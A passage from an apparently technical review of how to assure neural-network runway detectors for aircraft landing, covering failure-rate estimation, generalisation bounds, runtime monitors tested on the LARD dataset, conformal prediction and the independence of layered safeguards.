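In the main example, each input is a pair of numbers, and 62,500 boxes cover the whole square of possible inputs. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where the data are also densest, so weighting each box by how often inputs fall in it during use raises the estimated failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

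This estimate is still far below the ordinary test error of 1.80%, which should worry an applicant, because the test error is a fair estimate of the error rate in use if the test set follows operational frequencies. The treatment of empty boxes may explain part of the gap. Where the classifier is consistently wrong, its most common answer is also wrong, and the method counts those errors as successes. Zhao and colleagues concede that the voting rule is a strong assumption if such regions exist. Their reported upper confidence limit of 0.4899% is also doubtful, because putting their stated variance into their formula gives 0.88%. The lower figure fits only if the stated variance is actually a standard deviation.

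Images have far too many boxes to examine, so Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress the digits to eight numbers and the photographs to sixteen. They tested only the most probable regions of the compressed space, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 6.74 seconds per region, the photographs took about 43 hours of computing. They suggest testing enough regions to account for, say, 99% of use and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. That assumption is cautious, but it adds a percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

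The figures for photographs are also high because the method treats all images within each small region of pixel space as equally likely, including images with pixel changes that a camera would almost never produce. The estimate therefore mixes ordinary errors with sensitivity to artificial noise. Zhao and colleagues list the true distribution of natural variation within a small region as an unsolved problem.

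*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method by testing a random selection of regions around existing images and weighting the results by how often each region occurs in use. This makes the uncertainty easier to calculate, but it leaves regions without an existing image untested.

Engineers also use a faster way to measure rare errors. They can treat an error with a probability of one in a million as the last of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. With 1,000 samples per step, they need about 6,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need several million to find a few errors. This method can measure rates far below 3/*n*, but only for a distribution that a computer can sample, such as noise around a given picture, and not for next year's landings.

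For a runway detector, the weighted sum works better with parameter cells than with boxes of pixels. The LARD generator provides the correct runway corners for any simulated approach, so no vote is needed to label a cell, and flight recordings can provide the weights. It remains uncertain whether the simulated images in a cell represent the real ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The number of empty cells does not show how much they matter. If each of 100,000 recorded approaches is assigned to one of the million cells, for instance by the aircraft's position and orientation at a fixed distance from the runway, at least 90% of the cells will be empty, but many of those may be combinations that pilots rarely fly.

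The Good–Turing method estimates how often the next approach will fall in a cell that no earlier approach has reached. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea:

probability that the next case is new ≈ number of cells seen exactly once / number of cases

If 2,000 cells contain exactly one of the 100,000 approaches, the estimate is 2%. Removing an approach from the record would leave its cell empty only if that approach was alone there. This is true of 2,000 approaches, so 2% of approaches were new relative to all the others. More than 90% of the cells can therefore be empty while accounting for only about 2% of flights.

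This figure is a useful cautious estimate for an applicant. Even if the detector failed in every cell outside the record, those failures would affect only about 2% of approaches. The estimate is uncertain, and an estimate of zero would not prove that new conditions cannot occur.

The method also has to count approaches rather than images, because hundreds of successive images may fall in the same cell. Few cells then contain only one image, which makes the unseen share look close to zero.

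The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. With narrower intervals, more approaches are alone in their cells and the estimate rises. If every distinct pixel array counted as its own condition, nearly every image would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. The objection to parameter coverage would then fully apply, because the next image would almost certainly be new. The estimate also doesn't show which differences between images affect the detector. Nor does it account for conditions that nobody recorded, so a new kind of glare doesn't count as new if it occurs in a cell that already contains an approach.

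### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data used to measure it. The simplest version needs a test set that engineers have not used to choose or adjust the network. To know the average error to within *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*, they need at least ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) independent test images. That is about 15,000 images for one percentage point and 90% confidence, and 265 million for a hundredth of a percentage point and 99% confidence. The MLEAP report gives almost 50,000 for the first case, which doesn't fit its own formula.

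Other bounds start from the error on the training data and add an allowance for the network's capacity to memorise them. One that the MLEAP team tested, from McAllester (1998), has this form:

average loss in use ≤ training loss + √[(*C* + ln(1/*δ*) + 2.5 ln *n* + 8) / (2*n* − 1)]

The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, *n* is the number of training examples, and *C* measures how far training has moved the network from a starting distribution chosen in advance. Networks with more trainable values usually have a larger *C*. With 60,000 images and 95% confidence, *C* must stay below about 1,160 to keep the allowance under 0.1.

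The MLEAP team first tried such bounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3 on this task, so an allowance must be well below that to be useful. Across six networks, nine bounds gave allowances between 1.2 and 147 after training. The measured gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4, so the networks did much better than the theorems could guarantee.

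Shrinking the network to 424,810 trainable values helped, reducing the best allowance to 0.54 and another from 14.4 to 0.8. According to the team, an allowance of 0.8 guarantees an average loss below about 1, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%. The smaller network was slightly less accurate on the test set, at 89% instead of 91%.

The team then calculated four bounds for each of the project's aviation tasks, before training with cautious assumptions and again with the trained networks.

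| Task | Trainable values | Allowances before training | Allowances after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance for drones | about 13,000 per network | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

For the photographs and the speech, the bounds were far too loose to use. The team estimates that tight bounds for networks of this size would require more than a billion training examples. For collision avoidance, the bounds were tight enough to show that the average prediction error is at most a few per cent. Each collision-avoidance network is small and was trained on more than 13 million table entries.

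Even this does not guarantee the right advisory. The networks predict a score for each manoeuvre, and the software chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Two scores may differ by only 1%, so a small prediction error can change the choice. The bounds were also tight only for the kind of system whose inputs engineers could instead check on a grid.

Upper limits, weighted estimates and generalisation bounds all assume that images in service follow the distribution from which the test images were drawn, or differ from it in a way that engineers can correct for. If 1% of future images showed a condition absent from that distribution and the detector failed on half of them, those images would add half a percentage point to the failure rate, however many tests the detector had passed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint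 report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, therefore treats ensuring that inputs fit the expected distribution as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on unseen data.

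## Runtime monitoring of what testing missed

Images that testing missed are less dangerous if onboard software can recognise them in flight. A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. With a good enough monitor, an applicant would have to show that a runway detector is right only on the images the monitor accepts, rather than on every image the camera might deliver. The applicant would also have to show that the aircraft can cope without the rejected images, for example by leaving the approach to the pilot.

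A monitor that rejected every image would make the network safe but useless, so engineers need two measures. The residual hazard is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share of all images that the network gets right but the monitor rejects.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check.

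| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Whether the operating conditions lie within the stated domain | Anything that no operating parameter describes |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Whether the image resembles the training data | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Signs of error inside the network or in its output | Errors that leave no unusual trace there |

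Engineers test the detector within certain ranges of the operating parameters, and an ODD monitor then keeps the aircraft from using it outside those ranges. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a tool under development at DLR that uses one model of the ODD to generate test scenarios inside the domain and along its edges, measure their coverage, and supply the rules for a monitor. Because an ODD monitor consists of explicit rules, engineers can verify it much like ordinary software. But a monitor that reads only position and orientation cannot detect a dirty lens.

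The term "OOD" causes some confusion because many researchers use it for methods that examine a network's internal values, which Dario and colleagues count as OMS monitors. An unusual internal value may mean that the image is strange or that the network has made an error on an ordinary image, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

### A trial on runway images

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind and tried them on LARD. Of 12,212 synthetic training images, only 7,868, or 64%, lay within the dataset's own ranges for the six operating parameters. They discarded the rest, then trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because such images are very similar. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images outside the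 parameter ranges.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common object detector. It draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. A box matched if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together.

The monitors worked in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor compared the six parameters with their permitted ranges. The trial took the values from the dataset, while an aircraft would get them from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The monitor did not check weather or light, because LARD has no record of them.
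2. The OOD monitor calculated four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, the variety of its pixel values (entropy) and the number of edges. It rejected the image if any property was more extreme than in nearly all the training images, with a cutoff of about 1%.
3. The OMS monitor examined the numbers that the network's last layer before the output produced for each detected runway. The researchers had collected these numbers for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejected a detection that fell outside all of these ranges.

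The first three columns of results below come from the paper, and the other three follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images | Real errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
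| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 38% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the detector's errors, far more than any one did alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. They also acknowledge that using all three made the system lose correct results on 31.1% of all images.

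### How much of the gain is chance

Any monitor that rejects images will catch some errors by luck. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would catch 40.8% of the errors, or 8.2% of all images. Choosing which images to reject added only 1.5 percentage points, or about 32 of the 2,212 images. The detector still erred on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks.

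The ODD monitor's result is the most relevant to parameter coverage. The detector erred on 19.6% of the images the monitor accepted, all of which had all six parameters within range, and on 22% of the images it rejected. The difference may be due to chance, because the monitor rejected about 450 images, which leaves the 22% uncertain by about two percentage points even if the images are independent. Knowing that an approach lay within the six ranges was almost no help in predicting whether this detector would find the runway.

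One could argue that the ODD monitor's purpose is to enforce the limits of use, whether or not the detector works beyond them. On that view, its rejections don't count against it, and we can measure only what the other two monitors do with images inside the domain. They reject about a quarter of those images and lower the error rate from 19.6% to 17.7%.

Most of that effect came from the OMS monitor. About 38% of its rejections were real errors, nearly twice the share that random rejection would give, although it caught only a fifth of all errors. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected another 13.1% of all images. The detector had erred on 17.6% of these, the same as its error rate on all the images the other two monitors had accepted. On unaltered images, the OOD monitor did no better than chance.

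A much simpler rule, rejecting any output without a box, might have performed as well as all three monitors. Every test image shows exactly one runway, so an output without a box is always wrong, and software can detect this immediately. Dario and colleagues report that 86.9% of the detector's boxes were right and that it found 78.1% of the runways. These figures imply about 1,988 boxes for 2,212 images, so at least 224 images, or 10%, had no box. Rejecting them would cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to about 10% without reducing availability. The estimate is rough, because a detector that misses 21.9% of the runways should be wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, slightly more than the paper reports.

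### When the image changes but the parameters do not

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and orientation stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows some of the results for the OOD monitor on its own.

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Residual hazard with the OOD monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
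|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 31.9% | 0% | 99.8% | – |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Weak fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 40.0% | 26% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 94.7% | 23% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 41% |

With strong noise, the monitor removed the hazard by rejecting every image, which is sensible when sensor noise makes the detector fail four times out of five. With weak noise, the monitor rejected almost all the images, although the detector was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. Rejecting foggy images is easier to defend, since LARD's domain permits only clear weather. The OOD monitor compensates for the ODD monitor's lack of a visibility parameter, though it accepted 60% of the images with weak fog.

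Frosted blur makes an image look as if it was taken through frosted glass. At medium severity, the OOD monitor left a residual hazard of 32.7%, down from 38.6% without a monitor. The detector was right more often on the images the monitor rejected than on those it accepted, so random rejection would have worked slightly better. Adding the OMS monitor reduced the residual hazard to 27.5%, but the error rate among accepted images was still 41%. A likely reason is that the blur smears the runway's edges without much changing the image's overall brightness or saturation. Four image properties can omit something that matters to a detector, as can six operating parameters.

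The OMS monitor also did poorly with strong noise, where it caught only 4.7 of 81.6 percentage points. It examines the network's detections, so it probably has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

### What a better detector and better monitors would change

These results are a poor guide to how well monitoring can work. The detector was small and was trained on only 22 runways, and Dario and colleagues chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle. They conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use. They also treated each image separately. A camera that delivers ten images per second would still provide about six usable ones if the monitors rejected 41% at even intervals. But the rejections may not be evenly spaced, since a dirty lens affects every image of an approach.

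A more accurate detector would reduce the hazard, but a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false. The OMS monitor caught about 20% of the detector's errors and rejected about 8% of its correct results. If a detector erred on only one image in a thousand, a monitor with the same rates would raise about 400 false alarms for every error it caught.

Valentin and colleagues designed a more demanding check on the output, which relies on the known shape of the runway. Their network predicts the positions of the four corners and an uncertainty for each coordinate. The check then has four steps:

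1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear in the image from there.
3. Divide each remaining discrepancy by the predicted uncertainty, then square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the output if the total is too large.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six, which leaves two for detecting a contradiction. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the total exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore causes a false alarm on 1% of good outputs, and a threshold of 27.6 on one in a million.

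Valentin and colleagues tested the check by altering predictions so that the far end of the runway was 184 metres too close. No aircraft position is consistent with the altered predictions, and their totals were clearly separate from those for normal predictions. This is stronger evidence than the OMS result above, but it covers only one large, artificial fault. They also split LARD's training images at random, so the validation images probably showed runways that the network had already seen.

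The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If all four corners shift sideways together, the image looks much as it would after a small change in yaw, so there is still a position that fits. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors would be undetectable. They also warn that the network may make badly wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar images, in which case the uncertainties the check relies on are also wrong.

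*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes complementing conventional OOD monitoring by checking inside the network for the features it needs to make a prediction. An alarm would identify the missing features, which is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that the image is unusual. Before such a monitor could support certification, someone would have to specify which features the task requires and show that they remain stable when the network is retrained.

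### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a network's output so that the true answer falls inside it with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers want a margin for the left edge of the runway box and have 99 images not used for training. On each image, they measure how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one. They then move the left edge of every new box outward by the 90th smallest distance. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors, so the margin is large enough at least 90% of the time.

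Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply this method to all four edges of the box. A runway counts as covered only if no edge cuts it off, so they divide the permitted failure probability *α* equally among the edges. The result is

probability that the enlarged box contains the whole runway ≥ 1 − *α*

They tried it on LARD with two detectors and an *α* of 30%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, a little more than the guaranteed 70%. The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels per edge, depending on the detector and on whether they added a fixed number of pixels or a fixed percentage.

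Both detectors scored 97% or more on the usual measure, which is based on overlap with the true box. When Zouzou and colleagues counted a box only if it also contained the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Enlarging the boxes by the margin raised the scores to between 53% and 57%. Containing the entire runway matters for landing because the next network can't find a corner that the box has cut off.

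A failure probability of 30% is far higher than aviation allows, and lowering it takes more data. With four edges, the method needs at least 4/*α* − 1 calibration images to set a finite margin. For an *α* of one in a million, that is almost 4 million images. Even if engineers used all 2,315 of LARD's test images for calibration, they could not get a finite margin for an *α* below about 0.17%.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so the method could fail on every runway with worn markings if such runways were rare enough. This version also doesn't raise an alarm. It enlarges every box by the same number of pixels or the same percentage, so the margin doesn't show which images are difficult. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the conditions of use, so it can't replace a monitor that checks whether conditions have changed.

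### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The OOD monitor's weak results on unaltered runway images have a more general explanation. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for the errors engineers want to detect. Three of these researchers later worked on the runway study.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor to separate the two ideas. They mixed ordinary test images with images from other datasets, images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and adversarial images. They knew where each image came from, so they could reject exactly the unfamiliar ones. They did this for 27 combinations of data and two networks.

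Even this perfect monitor missed errors, because the networks also erred on some familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. It also rejected many correct answers. One moderate increase in brightness reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that treated all the brighter images as unfamiliar would have rejected about four correct answers for every error.

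Guérin and colleagues recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches. This changes which monitor looks best, because the monitors ranked differently at detecting errors than at detecting unfamiliar images. It also suggests building monitors without the training images that the network misclassified. Leaving these out raised the share of errors caught by a monitor like the OMS monitor above from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss in precision. Dario and colleagues adopted this step.

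OOD monitoring is still useful under this view because it can warn that images in service no longer resemble those used to measure the detector's error rate. Such a warning means that the measured rate may no longer apply, though the detector may still be correct on that particular image.

### Whether a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

A learned monitor has to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones after training only on familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no learning method can do this in every case. When the two groups overlap, the same image could belong to either, so some errors are unavoidable. They also proved that learning can fail when the groups do not overlap, because a finite set of training images fits many different boundaries between the groups and does not show which one is right.

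The theorems do not rule out useful monitors. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under further conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, refine both parts of this result. They prove that having familiar and unfamiliar images in separate groups does not guarantee learning, even if the learner may collect as many images as it likes before it stops. Learning is possible, however, if a known minimum distance separates the two groups. The monitor can then safely accept any image within that distance of a training image, because no unfamiliar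 image can be that close.

The monitor accepts most familiar images from a runway camera only if the training images lie densely enough among them. If those familiar images vary in many directions, this takes an unmanageable number of training images, which is the problem this solution was meant to avoid. A minimum distance is also unlikely to exist for conditions such as fog or dirt on the lens, because they build up gradually from nothing.

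Engineers could instead train the monitor on examples of unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put cups and skyscrapers in a class for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to porcupines. An applicant who trained a runway monitor on pictures of fog and snow would have the same difficulty with an unforeseen kind of glare.

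Relying on the detector's own internal values doesn't avoid the problem, because a network learns only the distinctions its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common distance-based monitor ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image of an aircraft, cat or truck only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger networks trained on more varied images did better, but even one trained on images from across the internet left some unfamiliar images indistinguishable from familiar ones. Monitors can also be deceived.

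The runway study's results suggest that its OOD monitor lacked coverage. If the monitor rejected the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of four properties, it should have rejected at most 8% of images that resembled its training data. It rejected about 18% of the unaltered test images that had passed the ODD monitor. These images met the same limits on position and orientation as the training images, but they came from 79 new runways, and the monitor had been fitted to images from far fewer.

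## Layered assurance and the independence of its layers

In layered assurance, the applicant argues that wrong guidance from a runway detector can endanger the aircraft only if several safeguards fail on the same approach. No single kind of evidence then has to show that the detector is right on every image. A monitor that misses half of the detector's errors is still useful if another safeguard catches most of the errors it misses. The strength of the argument depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

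### The layers around a runway detector

The layers address different parts of the objection to parameter coverage. That objection had four premises: the network receives only pixels, many images share the same parameter values, one image is enough to cover a cell, and the network can be right on some images in a cell and wrong on others.

| Layer | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
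| Parameter coverage | Finds failures that follow the listed parameters; several images per cell remove the reliance on a single one | Whatever else varies within a cell |
| Robustness tests and proofs | Show that the network is not right on one image and wrong on another within a small neighbourhood or a modelled range | Images outside that neighbourhood or model |
| Runtime monitor | Concedes all four premises but stops some wrong outputs | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
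| Cross-check against another sensor | The network receives only pixels, but the aircraft has other measurements | Errors too small for the other sensor to reveal, and faults that affect both |
| Pilot or go-around | Turns a detected failure into a climb and a second attempt | Failures that nobody detects in time |

Many images share the same parameter values, and no layer changes that. The cross-check can still use the parameters, because they are what the output has to match. Software can calculate distance and angles from the detected runway corners and compare them with values from satellite navigation and inertial sensors.

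The other sensor's error limits this check. Suppose a satellite receiver can be off by 15 metres and the camera system is allowed an error of 5 metres. Two healthy systems can then disagree by 20 metres, so the alarm must be set to sound only above that distance. If the camera system is wrong by 35 metres and the receiver by 15 metres in the same direction, they disagree by only 20 metres and no alarm sounds. The check is also unavailable if the receiver is jammed, which is one of the situations when an airline might want a camera.

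A go-around needs time. The approach in LARD 2.0 ends 280 metres before the runway, about four seconds away at 70 metres per second.

### The price of a common cause

Suppose three safeguards each miss one in 100 of the detector's failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as fog that blinds the camera, the monitor and the pilot together. If *p* is the share of failures that each safeguard misses and *c* is the share of those misses with a common cause, then

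share that all three miss = *cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]³

With *p* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in 1,000. The common cause makes the combination about a thousand times more likely to fail.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Failures that all three safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
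| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

A fourth safeguard would leave the last figure at about one in 1,000 if the same fog disabled it, but would reduce the figure to about one in 100,000 if it worked in fog and missed one failure in 100 for unrelated reasons.

If the detector fails on one approach in 1,000, three independent safeguards leave one dangerous approach in a billion, which meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures on a two-hour flight. With the common cause, one approach in a million is dangerous, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

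Engineers can measure each safeguard separately. About 300 detector failures, all caught, can show with 95% confidence that a safeguard misses no more than 1%. Showing directly that the combination misses no more than one in a million would require about three million detector failures, or three billion approaches at the rate above. An applicant therefore has to use the design to argue that the safeguards are independent. A small trial cannot establish independence either. The three monitors in the LARD trial left a residual hazard of 10.5%, close to the 10.0% predicted by the formula for independent monitors, but monitors that reject images almost at random would match that formula anyway.

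### Evidence that separate designs fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this can disappoint even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team is more likely to get those wrong. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it, then

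probability that two programs both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose programs fail on 10% of inputs in a difficult tenth of the domain and never fail elsewhere. Each fails on 1% of inputs overall, but two fail together on one input in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Three fail together on one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

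Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The versions were individually reliable, and six passed all one million tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently.

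Neural networks are also prone to fail together because they often learn from the same data. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared which images networks and people misclassify. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, made strikingly similar errors even when their architectures differed. The overlap between their errors and people's was little more than expected by chance. This supports counting a pilot as a different kind of safeguard, at least when the pilot can see the runway.

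*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that networks' errors become less correlated as their training differs more, including in the data used. A second runway detector with a new architecture but the old images would therefore add less assurance than one trained on other images by another method. Language models also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

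An applicant can easily end up relying on this assumption. One example is the landing system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), which Daedalean studied with the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The system averages several networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights, and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. This method assumes that the networks make dissimilar errors, which the team says a complete assessment would have to justify. On one runway, the averaged predictions were clearly biased because the networks shared an error that averaging could not remove. The training data probably contained too little data from similar runways. The team left this runway out of its calculation of performance guarantees.

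*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. This can help an applicant, because if the inputs that are hard for one program are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A camera and a satellite receiver come closer to this ideal than two cameras do, since fog does not disturb satellite signals and jamming does not blur a picture.

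### A simple guard around a complex component

A run-time assurance architecture lets an unproven component control the aircraft while simpler, verified software monitors it and can take over. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration of this design with a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft, the same task TaxiNet performs. The design follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of complex functions.

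Some of the monitors check the network's output for impossible or inconsistent values. Others check the aircraft itself without using the network, for example whether it is still on the runway. The safeguards have to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily. Collins Aerospace reports that when the team put a simulated defect into the network, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the monitors work against a defect the team chose, but not how often they would miss others.

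Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give a reason to prefer such simple guards in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. Their argument avoids the assumption that two channels fail independently:

1. The complex channel fails on a random occasion with probability *p*.
2. The simple channel has some fault with probability *q*. If it has none, it never fails.
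3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before the occasion arises, so the occasion cannot affect it.
4. Both channels therefore fail on a random occasion with a probability of at most *p* × *q*.

If a steering network fails on one trip in 1,000 (*p*) and engineers see a 1% chance that the guard has a fault (*q*), the chance that both fail on a trip is at most *p* × *q*, or one in 100,000. This assumes that *p* and *q* are known. In practice, engineers have to estimate both, and a mistaken belief about the task could make both estimates too low.

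The theorem helps with a guard that checks a position against the runway's edges, whose logic may well be perfect, but not with a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, which is certain to miss some. Even with the guard, a bad position reading could still cause an error. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of project slides, raises the same difficulty in the question of whether monitors and backups can really be simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing, the backup can be as simple as braking. A landing aircraft has to climb away, so its guard must act earlier and needs a reliable position in three dimensions.

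### Integrity checks from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers in aircraft compare redundant signals to detect a faulty one. They also calculate a protection level, a limit that the position error will exceed only with a stated small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. If the protection level is too large for the operation, the crew is not allowed to use the system.

Valentin and colleagues had transferred the fault check to runway corners, and Bougacha and colleagues cite it in the LARD 2.0 paper as work on the assurance of landing pipelines. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, add the missing limit. For each corner, they find the fault that would shift the calculated position most while contradicting the other corners least. They then calculate how large this fault could become before the check would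 almost certainly notice it. The protection level is

(position error per unit of contradiction) × (largest contradiction likely to escape) + margin for ordinary noise

The calculation uses the worst corner and is repeated for each direction. In a simulation with a typical error of one pixel, an aircraft one kilometre from the runway had a protection level of more than 400 metres along its path, because four corners contain too little redundancy. With 20 points along the runway edges, the protection level fell to about 32 metres. At two kilometres, taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument reduced it from more than 700 metres to less than 140 metres, but a fault in that instrument would then also affect the position estimated from the camera.

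The calculation assumes that each point fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000. Satellite operators have records of past faults to support such figures, but nobody has equivalent records for neural networks. With four corners, the method can only allow for one fault at a time. This is reasonable if faults are independent, because two or more corners would then be wrong on only about six images in 100 million. But if glare or worn paint caused a tenth of each corner's faults to be shared with its neighbour at the same end of the runway, double faults would occur on about two images in 100,000, twice the entire risk that the simulation allows.

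The check also relies on the uncertainties that the network reports. Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging these by about 20% for safety-critical use. If true errors are 20% larger than reported, a threshold meant to reject 1% of good outputs will reject about 4%.

Combining sensors can weaken a cross-check in a similar way. In the landing system of *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), a filter merges camera measurements with those of other sensors, so accurate uncertainties become a functional requirement. Such a filter gives more weight to sensors that report less uncertainty. If a camera reports a typical error of 2 metres and another sensor 10 metres, the camera gets 96% of the weight. A camera error of 50 metres then moves the combined position by 48 metres. Comparing the camera with this combined position would hide most of the disagreement between the two sensors,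 which a direct comparison before merging would reveal.

### One network, several levels of criticality

How dangerous a network's errors are also depends on what surrounds the network. Balduzzi and colleagues classified the failures of the same landing system twice, once for advising a pilot in clear daylight and once for landing without a pilot.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
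|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
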